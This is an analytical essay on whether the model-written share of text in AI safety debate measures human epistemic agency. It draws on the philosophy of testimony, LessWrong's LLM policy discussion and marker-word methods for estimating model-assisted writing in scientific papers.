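# Model-written text in AI safety debate as an indicator of human epistemic agency

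## What is being counted and what epistemic agency means

Safety discourse is the public written debate about the risks of artificial intelligence, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and how fast the technology will advance. Much of it happens on LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009 for people interested in reasoning well, and on the Alignment Forum, a more technical sister site where only members can post. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Researchers also post papers to arXiv, often before peer review, and submit them to peer-reviewed machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people post written reasons for the probabilities they give to future events.

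Writing matters more in AI safety than in fields with a long experimental record. Many of the disputes concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, so readers who want to check a claim often have to check a written argument. Even when there are experiments, most people learn about them from write-ups, and they find or miss the mistakes in reviews and comment threads.

Language models such as Claude and GPT now draft part of the writing in AI safety debate. The model-written share is the fraction of a body of text that a model drafted or substantially rewrote. One commenter treated it as a sign of how far people still do the thinking, under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the post in which LessWrong's staff announced new rules for model text. The commenter wrote that if such text came to dominate the site, that would show that the people who saw transformative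 AI coming early had more or less lost their "public rhetorical agency" over the course of history. Whether that follows depends on what agency means and exactly which text is being counted.

### Control over what one believes

Epistemic agency is a person's or group's control over what it comes to believe. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, describes that control as the ability to form and revise beliefs, and borrows an example to show how it can weaken. Claire grew up among racists, has learned that the evidence does not support what they taught her, and wants to shed the belief. AI leaves her free to do so, but targeted propaganda, a feed that omits opposing voices, and a ready supply of correlations without causal explanations all make the belief easier to keep than to change. On this account, agency comes in degrees and depends on surroundings as well as will. Coeckelbergh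 is writing about social media rather than drafting tools, but the point seems to carry over, since a writer with a finished draft is free to reject it, but rejecting it takes more work than accepting it.

Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, is more exact about what the control consists of. Someone who considers a question can affirm, deny or suspend judgment, and judges properly by choosing among these on the reasons in view at the time. Plenty of good knowledge doesn't involve this choice. A person may know who directed a film and have no idea where they learned it, which is fine in ordinary life. But in a courtroom, a laboratory or a seminar, people who assert something in their own name have to defend it, and may have to defend their competence as well. A belief from an excellent source can still fall short there, because its holder cannot now say why anyone should accept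 it. Sosa's examples are about memory and arithmetic, but much the same applies to a correct paragraph that someone pastes from a model. Even if the model is reliable on such matters, the person who posted the paragraph may be unable to tell a reader why it should be believed.

Some philosophers question whether the notion is needed. Neta (2015), reviewing Sosa's *Judgment and Agency*, describes epistemic agency as the capacity to choose to take on an endeavour that yields knowledge if it succeeds, and objects that Sosa never explains what separates an agent who chooses from a very complicated mechanism. *Epistemic Agency*, a chapter on Sosa's work, argues that Sosa could drop the notion without loss. These objections are serious for a theory of knowledge but matter less for measurement, because an observer can find out whether someone picked their own question, or can answer for a claim,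 without first settling what makes a choice free.

### Parts that can go missing separately

This control includes choosing the question, producing reasons, judging them, vouching for the conclusion, and revising it. A person can hand over any one of these activities and keep most of the rest.

Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, separates the choice of question from the deliberation that follows. A researcher who asks a model for ten project ideas, picks the first and works through it carefully has given up much of the choice but little of the deliberation. Another might bring a question they care deeply about and accept the model's first answer.

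Producing reasons is the part of deliberation that a person can most safely share. Matheson contrasts deliberating for oneself with mere deference, which is accepting a conclusion solely on someone's say-so. Deliberating for oneself is compatible with depending on others, who can supply the reasons and even teach us how to weigh them. By that standard, using a model's counterargument does not reduce a writer's epistemic agency, so long as the writer then weighs it. Weighing reasons is a separate step from having them. The definition Matheson takes from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg requires people to possess their reasons, appreciate their significance, and be able to explain how they bear on the conclusion if asked. A writer might have eight sound arguments that powerful AI will arrive soon and not know which two support the conclusion most.

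Vouching means standing behind a claim in front of others. The philosopher Catherine Elgin has a rule for it, which Larson, in *Responsibility to Reflect*, calls the Epistemic Imperative: use only those beliefs and principles of reasoning that you could advocate and endorse in a community of epistemic equals. Larson illustrates it with two believers. One grew up in a religion and reasons from its central tenet without ever having examined it. The other met the same religion as an adult, questioned its officials, and worked out what accepting the tenet would change. They now hold the same belief and act on it in the same way, but only the adult convert can say why. For anyone who hopes to read agency off a text this is an awkward pair, since a page on which each of them merely stated the tenet could be identical. (Whether model text can count as anybody's testimony at all is a further argument.)

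Epistemic agency also includes revising one's beliefs. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes human judgment as a loop in which people check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and stay open to changing their minds. A finished answer that shows no doubt or conflict puts its reader in a passive position. The paper ties this to a claim that models lack any internal machinery for verification, which fits poorly with systems that search, run code and check their own output. The concern about the reader does not depend on that claim. Someone who publishes a forecast rationale drafted by a model may defend it well enough at the time but not know which premise to alter when the news changes.

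### Agency in a group

A forum or a research field also forms and corrects beliefs, and its agency is not just the sum of its members'. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosophers Gunn and Lynch in distinguishing a narrow sense of epistemic agency, changing one's own beliefs, from a broad sense, adding to shared knowledge or shifting the norms by which others weigh evidence. Someone could keep the narrow kind and lose the broad kind if they reason as well as ever but nobody finds their posts among all the others.

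*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that individuals in turn depend on collective standards for part of their justification, and that bad incentives or malpractice can let those standards decay. When that happens, a reader who trusts a paper because it passed review is worse off through no fault of their own. Elgin (2025), in *Epistemic Ecology*, treats building such standards as itself an exercise of agency, which communities undertake to correct their mistakes. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, individuals both rely on communal standards and contribute to them, so autonomy and interdependence strengthen each other.

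This means a group can do all five activities even if no member does all five. One person picks the question, another supplies the argument, and a third finds the flaw in it. It also means a group can lose some epistemic agency while every member stays careful, for instance if they all take their questions from the same model.

Relying on a model that is usually right is not obviously a loss. Matheson's puzzle is that, for nearly any question, somebody else is better placed to answer it. His character Luna could work out the molecular formula of caffeine herself, but she would probably get it wrong, and she has a friend who is a chemist. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) responds to an argument it attributes to Ortmann, that reliance on AI requires only established reliability. It replies that when we depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands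 the answer, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When no human understands a model's output, there is a gap in the community's understanding. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a community that depends entirely on systems it cannot question, replace or govern has lost some intellectual autonomy, however reliable those systems are.

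The two sides are partly talking about different goods. Ortmann's condition concerns getting things right, while the reply concerns who understands and controls the result, so a field could get better answers and have less agency. The reliability condition is also harder to apply to safety discourse. A track record is hard to establish because many safety claims can't be checked for years, and some of the claims are about the models whose reliability is in question.

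### What the share is a share of

A percentage of "AI text" depends on several decisions, beginning with the unit counted. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of published US news articles are partially or fully AI-generated. This estimate counts documents. If all the articles were the same length, the same estimate could mean that a model wrote anywhere from just above zero (a sentence here and there) to 9% of the words.

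A count of model-written text also depends on how much model involvement qualifies. LessWrong's rules treat text as model output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a model substantially revised a person's draft. They exempt light editing, code, and text that a person wrote in their own words using facts and arguments from research with a model. One commenter objected that knowing whether the facts came from a model matters far more than knowing whether the words did. The objection has force if the concern is epistemic agency, because the rules draw their line mainly at wording and so exempt text whose reasons came from a model. Such text is model-assisted rather than model-written, so a measure of the model-written share excludes it.

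The last decision is whether to count submissions, published posts or views. Suppose a forum receives 100 submissions, 40 of them drafted by a model. Moderators reject 35 of those 40 and publish everything else, so 5 of the 65 published posts are model-drafted. Those five posts receive 250 of the forum's 10,000 post views.

| Where one counts | Total | Model-drafted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 posts | 40 | 40% |
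| Published | 65 posts | 5 | 7.7% |
| Read | 10,000 views | 250 | 2.5% |

All three shares correctly answer how much of the forum a model wrote. The submitted share reflects what writers submit. The published share also depends on how strict the moderators are, and the read share depends on both of these and on what readers choose to open. In this example, readers open a model-drafted post 50 times on average and any other post about 160 times.

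The mixing matters most when someone compares two years. Suppose model-drafted submissions double to 80, the other 60 stay as they were, and moderators now reject 75 of the model-drafted ones. The submitted share rises from 40% to 57%, but the published share stays at 5 posts in 65 and doesn't reflect the large change in writers' behaviour. The published share could also rise because moderators relaxed their standards, even if writers' behaviour stayed the same.

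The right count depends on the question. The submitted share is more useful for judging whether contributors still think for themselves. The read share is more useful for judging what the community takes in, which is closer to agency in the broad sense, although it counts views and a view can be a ten-second skim.

### When a share would be a valid indicator

An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The model-written share of text indicates epistemic agency only if it changes when agency changes and stays the same when only writing habits change. One can easily describe writers for whom it meets neither condition.

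The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, commenting on the LessWrong rules, described dictating a rough draft, having Google's model Gemini turn the recording into prose in the style of his earlier posts, and then editing the result. On a literal reading of the rules, much of that text is model output, though the moderators replied that it was fine. Yet the question, the reasons and the willingness to answer for them all seem to be Nanda's. If this kind of dictation spread through a forum, a strict count of model-written text would rise steeply, but agency would hardly change. A writer could instead ask a model what to write about, accept its argument whole, and retype it in their own words, and the model-written share of that post would be zero. If this habit spread, people would be handing over the question, the reasons and the judging of them, but the count would not rise.

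Such cases alone do not invalidate the indicator. A proxy can still be useful if exceptions are rare, or at least if their frequency stays steady. Most people who let a model write for them may also let it judge for them, in which case the share of model-written text would be a rough but usable guide. But this link depends on habits and incentives, which change. Once a forum penalizes prose that sounds like a model, its members have a reason to reword the model's text but leave its argument unchanged, and the link may no longer hold.

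Testing the link would require a measure of agency that is independent of the text. One could ask authors to defend their claims without a model, find out where their questions came from, or raise a good objection and see whether they revise the right premise, and then check whether the share of model-written text predicts any of these results. It might predict some parts of agency and not others. A high share could be a decent warning that authors cannot vouch for what they posted, but useless for judging who chose the question, because the wording of a post usually does not show who thought of asking it.

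## Whether authorship of text shows who did the thinking

The wording of a post rarely shows who chose its question, but it might show who did the rest of the thinking. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) makes the fullest case for caring who wrote a text, and LessWrong's staff later used its argument in their rules. Testimony here means a statement that someone offers as their own belief and that others can question them about.

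### The mind behind the words

TsviBT argues that readers care about the words people share, but care more about the mind that produced them, including how it reached this thought and what it might think next. TsviBT also claims that text from a language model, as of 2025, has no such mind behind it. If both claims are true, model text cannot serve the same purpose in communication as a person's text. TsviBT concludes that nobody should share model text as though a person had written it, and that readers would be unwise to read it that way.

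TsviBT argues that text does not "screen off" thought, meaning that someone who has read a text can still learn a good deal from finding out how it came about. One fact screens off another if someone who already knows the first learns nothing more from the second. TsviBT is answering the possible objection that readers see only the text, so two posts with the same wording should affect a reader in the same way, even if one took months of work and the other took a minute with a chatbot.

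In a reply to a commenter, TsviBT compared this to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host then opens a different, empty door. If the host knew where the prize was and avoided it, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to miss the prize, switching wins only half the time. The contestant sees the same open door in both cases, so working out the odds requires knowing how the host chose it. Similarly, the sentence "I reran the evaluation and the result held up" is good evidence if the author reran the evaluation, but almost no evidence if a model added the sentence because posts of this kind often contain one.

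Knowing how a text was produced also matters after publication. People stake some reputation on what they assert, and readers keep rough track of who has been right about what. Readers also trace claims back to their sources. In one of TsviBT's examples, David thinks a group should ostracize Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, so David has only one source when he thinks he has two. Similarly, two forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive could agree because both forecasters asked the same model.

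The essay also treats writing as a kind of thinking. In TsviBT's experience, writing always brings new thoughts, so a person who skips it misses them, just as generating a video of your lookalike exercising doesn't make you fitter. This argument bears most directly on epistemic agency because it concerns the effect on the writer, not only on the reader. It is thinly supported, since TsviBT offers only personal experience, and plenty of people work out their ideas by talking or running experiments.

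Some people will say that they did their thinking before asking a model to write it up. TsviBT argues that if the text contains something surprising that they didn't check, they don't know enough to post it, and if they did check it, they could write something better themselves. One commenter called the second claim false, because making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. The commenter seems right, especially about people writing in a second language.

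TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the model's text. It also weakens if the person changes nothing but checked carefully enough that they would have changed any of a hundred points if it had been wrong. A measure of the model-written share would give that person's post the same score as one that nobody read before posting.

The argument is an awkward defence of using the share of model-written text as an indicator. If the same text can come from very different amounts of thinking, nobody can tell from the text how much thinking went into it, and a detector analyses only the text. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that readers see less of how an author thinks when a model has written the post, however much the author thought.

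### Claims that stand without their author

Another commenter replied that most writing is about the world and should be judged by how well it matches the world. Suppose a future GPT-7 writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and then translates the proof into ordinary prose. The commenter would want to read the prose version, provided the translation was reliable and somebody disclosed the model's part. The commenter would also want to read GPT-7's forecasts if it had a record of beating human experts on similar questions.

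By autumn 2026 mathematicians had something close to this. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, complains that even experts found most of the new AI-produced papers hard to read. Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude to write a clearer version of one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. Readers can use that version without knowing what Claude believes. As Gasarch points out, someone still has to judge whether the statement that Lean checked is the theorem stated in the prose, but they can do so by comparing the two texts.

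The reply applies to some claims more than others. A third commenter imagined two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unproven claim about number sequences generated by a simple rule. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans. Anyone with a computer can check the number, so it doesn't matter who found it, but the interviews are worthless if a model made them up.

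Safety discourse has posts of both kinds. An experiment with published code resembles the example of the number, and a researcher's account of what colleagues say in private resembles the example of the interviews. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 falls between the two. Readers can examine the argument, but they can't check its conclusion for years, so they also give weight to the forecaster's judgment. TsviBT's answer to the GPT-7 comment relied on cases like this, in which people stake their reputations on claims that are hard to verify.

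### Ghostwriters, dictation and translation

People already accept a good deal of text that the person who signed it did not write. A minister who reads out an aide's speech has still made the promises in it. But a commenter on the essay argued that hiring a ghostwriter to expand your rough draft is open to nearly the same objection as using a model, and that the practice has avoided becoming a problem only because ghostwriters cost far more than a few tokens (the units in which companies price model output).

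Ghostwriting seems to show that people can take responsibility for text they did not write. It does not show that they did the reasoning, which speechwriters often supply along with the words. The cost of hiring a ghostwriter also seems to matter, because someone who pays for one has usually decided that they have something to say, whereas a person can ask a model for an essay without having decided anything.

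Dictation gives the author a stronger claim, since the content is theirs as well as the signature. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives the example of a smartphone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother. Despite the complicated technology in between, the message is still the brother's testimony, because he thought of it and sent it. Neel Nanda's dictated posts are further from direct testimony, because Gemini chooses many of the words. A Dutch commenter on TsviBT's essay defended a similar use by saying that his directness can put readers off and that having a model adapt his wording is like having it translated.

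This defence works only if the model preserves the writer's meaning. A mathematics student in the same discussion described a supervisor who repeatedly ran the student's rough notes through a model and sent them back with the ideas garbled. A phone that reads a message aloud can't garble its ideas this way. Experiments can measure how often a model changes the meaning of what it rewrites, but a reader can't tell whether a particular post was rewritten faithfully until someone compares it with its source.

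### Whether a model can testify

TsviBT's second premise, that no mind stands behind model text, has held up less well than the rest of the argument. TsviBT claimed that nothing behind the text would correct itself, run experiments or search for relevant ideas. A commenter objected at the time that GPT-5 wrote code and corrected itself when given a hard enough task. TsviBT replied that the investigations that matter are those that produce interesting new concepts. Models have since produced the central ideas of important mathematical papers, which makes the premise hard to defend in its original form. If there is something behind the text, the text may be the model's own testimony.

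Most philosophical theories rule this out. Freiman finds three assumptions in them: a testifier must intend to tell people something, must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and must be someone we can trust, which implies that they could betray us and not merely malfunction. Freiman agrees that conversational systems fail on all three, but thinks people plainly gain knowledge from them, and so proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony". A person learns something by AI-testimony if these conditions hold:

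- the output states a true proposition, or allows the person to infer one;
- an AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved;
- the person experiences it much as they would experience a human's statement.

Responsibility for the output stays with the people and institutions behind the system.

In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) identifies a problem with the condition about human involvement in Freiman's concept of AI-testimony. A student puts an essay question about the collapse of the Soviet Union to several models and hands in one of the answers. The professor sees that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student selected the answer, the essay may not count as AI-testimony. Bell notes that the same problem arises with unattributed model text in journalism and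 politics. It also arises with model-drafted forum posts, so Freiman's concept fits a private chat better than the text counted towards a model-written share.

Bell prefers to treat a model as if it were a human testifier and check, for each question, whether it shares the relevant features. To choose between two experts, a layperson might look at their track records, their biases, and whether other experts agree with them. Models have counterparts of all three, though they may lack sincerity and have nothing to lose by being wrong. This approach seems workable for forecasts that resolve within months. It helps much less with arguments about systems nobody has built, where neither models nor people have a track record.

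Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that a machine's output is testimony of any kind. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defend the claim and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but shows no sign of leaving, has not understood the words. A parrot trained to squawk "that is red" at red things may reliably indicate that something is red, as a light sensor would, but it hasn't claimed anything. Sparrow and Flenady put AI outputs in the same class as the parrot's squawks.

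The comparison is a poor fit for systems that find new proofs and act on their own conclusions. But the point about responsibility doesn't depend on it, since people still can't hold a model to account as they can hold each other. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise, that making an assertion requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker. An AI that lacks this ability may pass on knowledge, but not by asserting it.

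Sparrow and Flenady argue that a person who vouches for a model's output, taking responsibility for it, turns it into a claim that others can use as a reason. But if a reader disputes the claim, answering "the machine said so" only excuses the person who vouched and gives the reader no reason to believe it. Posting under one's own name arguably counts as accepting responsibility, but it doesn't make a person able to defend the claim. Sparrow and Flenady worry about whether it is fair to hold people to claims they could never have defended.

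*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) traced models' usual denial of consciousness through their training data. The denial was almost absent from the bulk of the text that models are trained on, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers use afterwards to shape their behaviour. Šekrst holds that such a statement counts as evidence about a state only if, roughly, the words refer to that state and the state helps to produce the words. The second condition is also a useful test for model text that people post. "I'm about 70% confident" shows what the poster thinks only if the poster's confidence influenced the number.

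One can ask about human agency without settling any of this. As one commenter on TsviBT's essay put it, model text is "not your testimony", whether or not it is testimony. A forum of thoughtful models sincerely reporting what they had worked out might be worth reading, but it would give little evidence of whether people were still thinking for themselves.

### Four combinations of text and reasoning

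Wording and reasoning can each come mostly from a person or mostly from a model, and there are real cases of all four combinations. Two come from a LessWrong post that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published in 2025, after generating it with Claude Opus 4.1 and editing it substantially. The commenter with the veterans example was uneasy that the post contained personal statements, such as one about spending a lot of time unsupervised online as a teenager. Shlegeris had also published the draft he wrote before using the model, and the commenter found the personal statements there word for word. The draft is human text with human reasoning. The final post has the same reasoning in wording that Claude reworked, although the commenter found it hard to say whether the post counts as model-generated.

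In one case from theoretical computer science, people reworked a model's ideas. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best earlier deterministic method took time proportional to n·α(n), where n is the size of the network and α is a function that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Researchers had tried for decades to remove the α(n) factor without using randomness, and *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) did so.

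Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes some authors' account of how they produced an argument with OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The authors carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

The paper fits its cell only roughly. The authors say they reworked the treatment, which does not quite mean that they wrote every sentence. The model did not do all the thinking either. The question was decades old, and although the authors gave up most of one part of epistemic agency, producing reasons, they kept two others by judging the model's reasons and vouching for the result under their own names. Without their statement, a reader could not have told from the paper's wording where its ideas came from.

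The LessWrong thread *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* includes text for which a model did both the writing and the reasoning. The thread concerns natural latents, a mathematical account of the abstractions that different minds should come to share. One user posted an argument by Claude Opus 5 that a version of a conjecture was false, saying it was "above my head" but might be useful. Others were lowering a constant in a related bound from 698, which a participant credited to the model Fable, to below 7. Lean had checked the proof of that last bound, so nobody had to vouch for it. Claude's argument still needed someone to check it, which the user who posted it had admitted being unable to do.

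| | Mostly human reasoning | Mostly model reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly human text** | Shlegeris's first draft | The minimum-spanning-tree paper |
| **Mostly model text** | Shlegeris's final post; Nanda's dictated posts | Claude's argument in the natural-latents thread |

The model-written share is the bottom row of the table divided by the table's total. It counts Nanda's posts the same as an argument that its poster could not follow, and the minimum-spanning-tree paper the same as a draft that a person wrote unaided.

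### What the share can still show

These cases show that no cell is empty, but not how common each one is, and the frequencies decide whether the share is informative. Let *s* be the fraction of posts with mostly model text. Let *p* be the fraction of those posts in which a model also did most of the reasoning, and *q* the same fraction among posts with mostly human text. The fraction of all posts in which a model did most of the reasoning is then

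r = s·p + (1 − s)·q.

If nobody knows *p* and *q*, a share of 40% is compatible with any value of *r* from 0 to 100%. Suppose an audit found that *p* is 70% and *q* is 20%. Then *r* is 40%, and if the share rises to 60% while *p* and *q* stay the same, *r* rises to 50%. But if the rise came from people like Nanda, who use a model to write up their own ideas, and *p* fell to 50% as a result, *r* would fall slightly from 40% to 38% even though the share had risen.

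So a rising share is evidence of less human reasoning if *p* is larger than *q* and both stay fairly steady. *p* is probably larger now, because the easiest way to use a model's argument is to keep the model's wording. It is much more doubtful that both stay steady.

The inference from a low share to healthy human agency is even weaker. It holds only if *q* is small, and *q* is the harder fraction to observe because these posts can't be identified from their wording. Khanna, Putterman and Song disclosed where their ideas came from, but a forum member who retypes a model's argument has less reason to do so, particularly if the forum discourages model text.

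The best-supported inference is that a forum with more model-written text gives its readers less evidence of how its members think, regardless of how much thinking those members did in private. The loss is small for a Lean-checked bound and large for a forecast or a report of what someone saw inside a lab. The loss is also smaller when authors edit heavily, so a count that treats all posts above some threshold of model-written text alike will overstate it.

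### Evidence about who did the thinking

Some of the missing evidence is easy to provide. Comparing Shlegeris's draft with the later version was enough to resolve the worry about his personal statements. TsviBT similarly demands "Just give me the prompt", meaning the short raw version of the thought. Commenters objected that useful text often comes from a long conversation with many corrections, so no single prompt contains the idea. In those cases an author could publish the conversation. The value of drafts and transcripts as evidence still depends on the author's honesty, since a model can also write a convincing rough draft.

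Answers to questions are harder to fake, at least when the author has to respond live. TsviBT would ask the author for examples, definitions, possibilities they considered and dropped, and the points they are least sure of. Sparrow and Flenady require less of someone who vouches for a machine. That person usually needs some way to tell whether its outputs are right, but not a full explanation of how it works. It can be enough that they have seen it work reliably over time and that their peers trust their judgment. A forecaster could meet this standard by showing that a model's past forecasts on similar questions came true about as often as it predicted, even if they couldn't explain its latest forecast. The user in the natural-latents thread didn't claim to meet either standard.

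Good answers to questions about a claim show that its author understands it and can defend it, but not where it came from. Khanna, Putterman and Song carefully verified their argument and could presumably answer most questions about it, but the main ideas would still be the model's. Readers need a record of the work or the author's word to learn who had an idea. Understanding is easier to test. A forum could choose posts at random, some with mostly model text and some without, and interview their authors to estimate how often each group can defend what it published. It would have to repeat the interviews as habits changed.

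## Estimates from word frequencies in large collections of papers

Interviews can reach only a few dozen authors at a time. To estimate how much of a whole literature models have written or edited, researchers count words that models use far more often than people do. "Delve" is the best known of these marker words. A single "delve" is weak evidence that a model helped write an abstract, since people also used the word before 2022. But if the word suddenly becomes much more common across many thousands of abstracts, models are a likely reason.

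### How an excess of marker words becomes a share

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, applied this idea to 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Each paper has an introduction and sections for methods, results and discussion. The 379 marker words came from an earlier study that Kobak led in 2025. They suit any topic and include "these", "potential" and "delves". According to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), Kobak and his colleagues examined 15 million abstracts in that earlier study and concluded that models had helped with at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

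For each marker word, Holzwarth and colleagues measured the fraction of each month's papers that contain it at least once. They fitted a straight line to the 60 months from 2018 to 2022, almost all of them before the release of ChatGPT, and extended the line to the end of 2025. The extended line gives *p*, the fraction of papers that would contain the word if people had kept writing without models. The fraction that actually contain it is *q*. For "these" in abstracts in December 2025, *p* was 0.33 and *q* was 0.50. If the line is right, models account for the word's presence in an extra 17% of all abstracts that month.

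The share of abstracts that models touched must be larger than 17%, because models also edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Let β be the fraction of abstracts written with some help from a model, and let p_LLM be the fraction of those abstracts that contain the word. Then

q = (1 − β)p + β·p_LLM.

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives q − p = β(p_LLM − p), and so

β = (q − p)/(p_LLM − p).

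Nobody can observe p_LLM directly, because nobody knows which abstracts a model edited. But it is a fraction, so it can't exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible, which makes the result as small as possible:

β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p).

For "these", this gives at least 25% (0.17/0.67). About a quarter of the 67% of abstracts that would have lacked the word now contain it.

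The bound is still loose, since many model-edited abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues tighten it by counting papers that contain at least one word from a set. Rare words are useful in such a set. Suppose each of 100 marker words appears independently in 1% of human abstracts and 4% of model-edited ones, and that a model edited half of all abstracts. A single marker word gives a bound of only 1.5%. But 63% of human abstracts and 98% of model-edited ones contain at least one of the 100 words, so the same formula gives a bound of 48% for the set, close to the true 50%.

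A set can also be too large. If nearly every human paper contains one of the words, 1 − *p* is close to zero and a tiny error in *p* greatly changes the answer. So the researchers tried sets of all words below various frequency cutoffs, discarded those with large statistical errors, and kept the one that gave the highest bound. With that set, nearly all papers contain a marker word, so p_LLM must be close to 1 and they treat the bound as an estimate. On simulated collections of 100,000 texts, the procedure recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But the researchers supplied the human word frequencies directly, so the simulation did not test whether a line through the 2018–2022 frequencies predicts how people would have written in 2025.

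### What the biomedical papers show

By this method, 19% of papers showed signs of model use in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. A paper counts if a model helped with any part of it, so longer texts are more likely to count. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues also took random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. In December 2025, 68% of passages from Discussion sections showed signs of model use, compared with 32% of passages from Methods sections. The estimate for passages from anywhere in the main text was 40%.

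The difference between sections matters for a field that relies on argument. A Methods section records what people did, and a model that rewords "we incubated the cells for two hours" has little room to change the content. In a Discussion section, authors say what the results mean, which rival explanations remain and how sure they are. Much of the writing about AI risk is like a Discussion section throughout, and a post on whether a training method will still work on more capable systems may have no Methods section. If safety writers use models as biomedical authors do, models will have helped write the passages that contain the reasoning.

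However, comparisons between fields suggest the opposite. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of papers from all disciplines for pairs of marker words. Papers containing these pairs were 3.7 times as common in 2024 as in 2016–2022 in engineering and 2.9 times in information and computer science, but only 1.3 times in philosophy, history and law. Gray suggests that people in the humanities may resist using models because they make their arguments through the writing itself. Slow publication could explain some of the gap, since many humanities papers published in 2024 date from before models were popular, but mathematics is also slow to publish and had a high rate.

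Safety discourse has something in common with both groups, since many of its authors are computer scientists but much of what they write is closer to philosophy. I don't expect either comparison to settle where it falls, which is a reason to measure it directly.

The authors' first language probably matters as well. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that models were used in 85% of 2025 papers from South Korea and 28% of those from the UK. The UK estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 7 points, because it depends on a change of only a few points. The marker words used for this comparison appeared in 91% of UK papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025.

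The formula assumes that the papers models edited would otherwise have contained marker words as often as other papers, but the country results suggest that they would not have. In 2022 the words appeared in 92% of papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and in 79% of papers from elsewhere. Estimated model use in 2025 was 37% in the first group and 72% in the second. Models therefore seem to have edited more of the papers that would have lacked the words, so each edited paper raises *q* by more than the formula allows for and the estimate is too high. The average of the two groups' estimates, weighted by number of papers, is about 61%, but the pooled estimate with the same words was 68%. Some of that difference may have other causes, because the paper counts used as weights cover all the years since 2017 and some papers list no country. The simple gap *q* − *p*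 does not have this problem, though it is a much lower bound.

### The older mixture method

Most earlier estimates came from a method that needs samples of model-written text. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT, had a model reduce each one to an outline, and had it write a full paragraph from the outline. This produced human and model versions of roughly the same content. They measured how often each word occurs in the human sentences and in the model's, and treated newer papers as a mixture in which a fraction α of sentences follows the model's frequencies and the rest follow the human ones. Their estimate is the α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

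On test mixtures with known proportions, the method was off by less than 3.5 percentage points. Applied to 1.1 million papers, it estimated α for September 2024 at 22.5% in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. It gave 2.4% for computer science abstracts from November 2022, before ChatGPT could have been used, which roughly indicates its false positive rate. Having a model proofread the abstracts raised the estimate by only about 1 percentage point, so the method mostly detects heavier rewriting.

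Some of the same researchers first used the method on peer reviews, which are part of the debate in machine learning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* gives their estimate that models had substantially modified 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a language-technology conference. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that the method had errors of less than 2.4% on mixtures of human and model-written reviews from machine-learning conferences.

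The weak point of these estimates is the sample of model text. For computer science abstracts on arXiv in early 2024, Liang and colleagues' method gave 18%, while Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, used a similar method and got about 35%. Geng and Trotta made their model text by giving GPT-3.5 real abstracts and telling it to "revise the following sentences". A light revision like this probably changes word frequencies less than writing a paragraph from an outline does. If each model-edited abstract differs less from a human one, it takes more of them to explain the same overall change.

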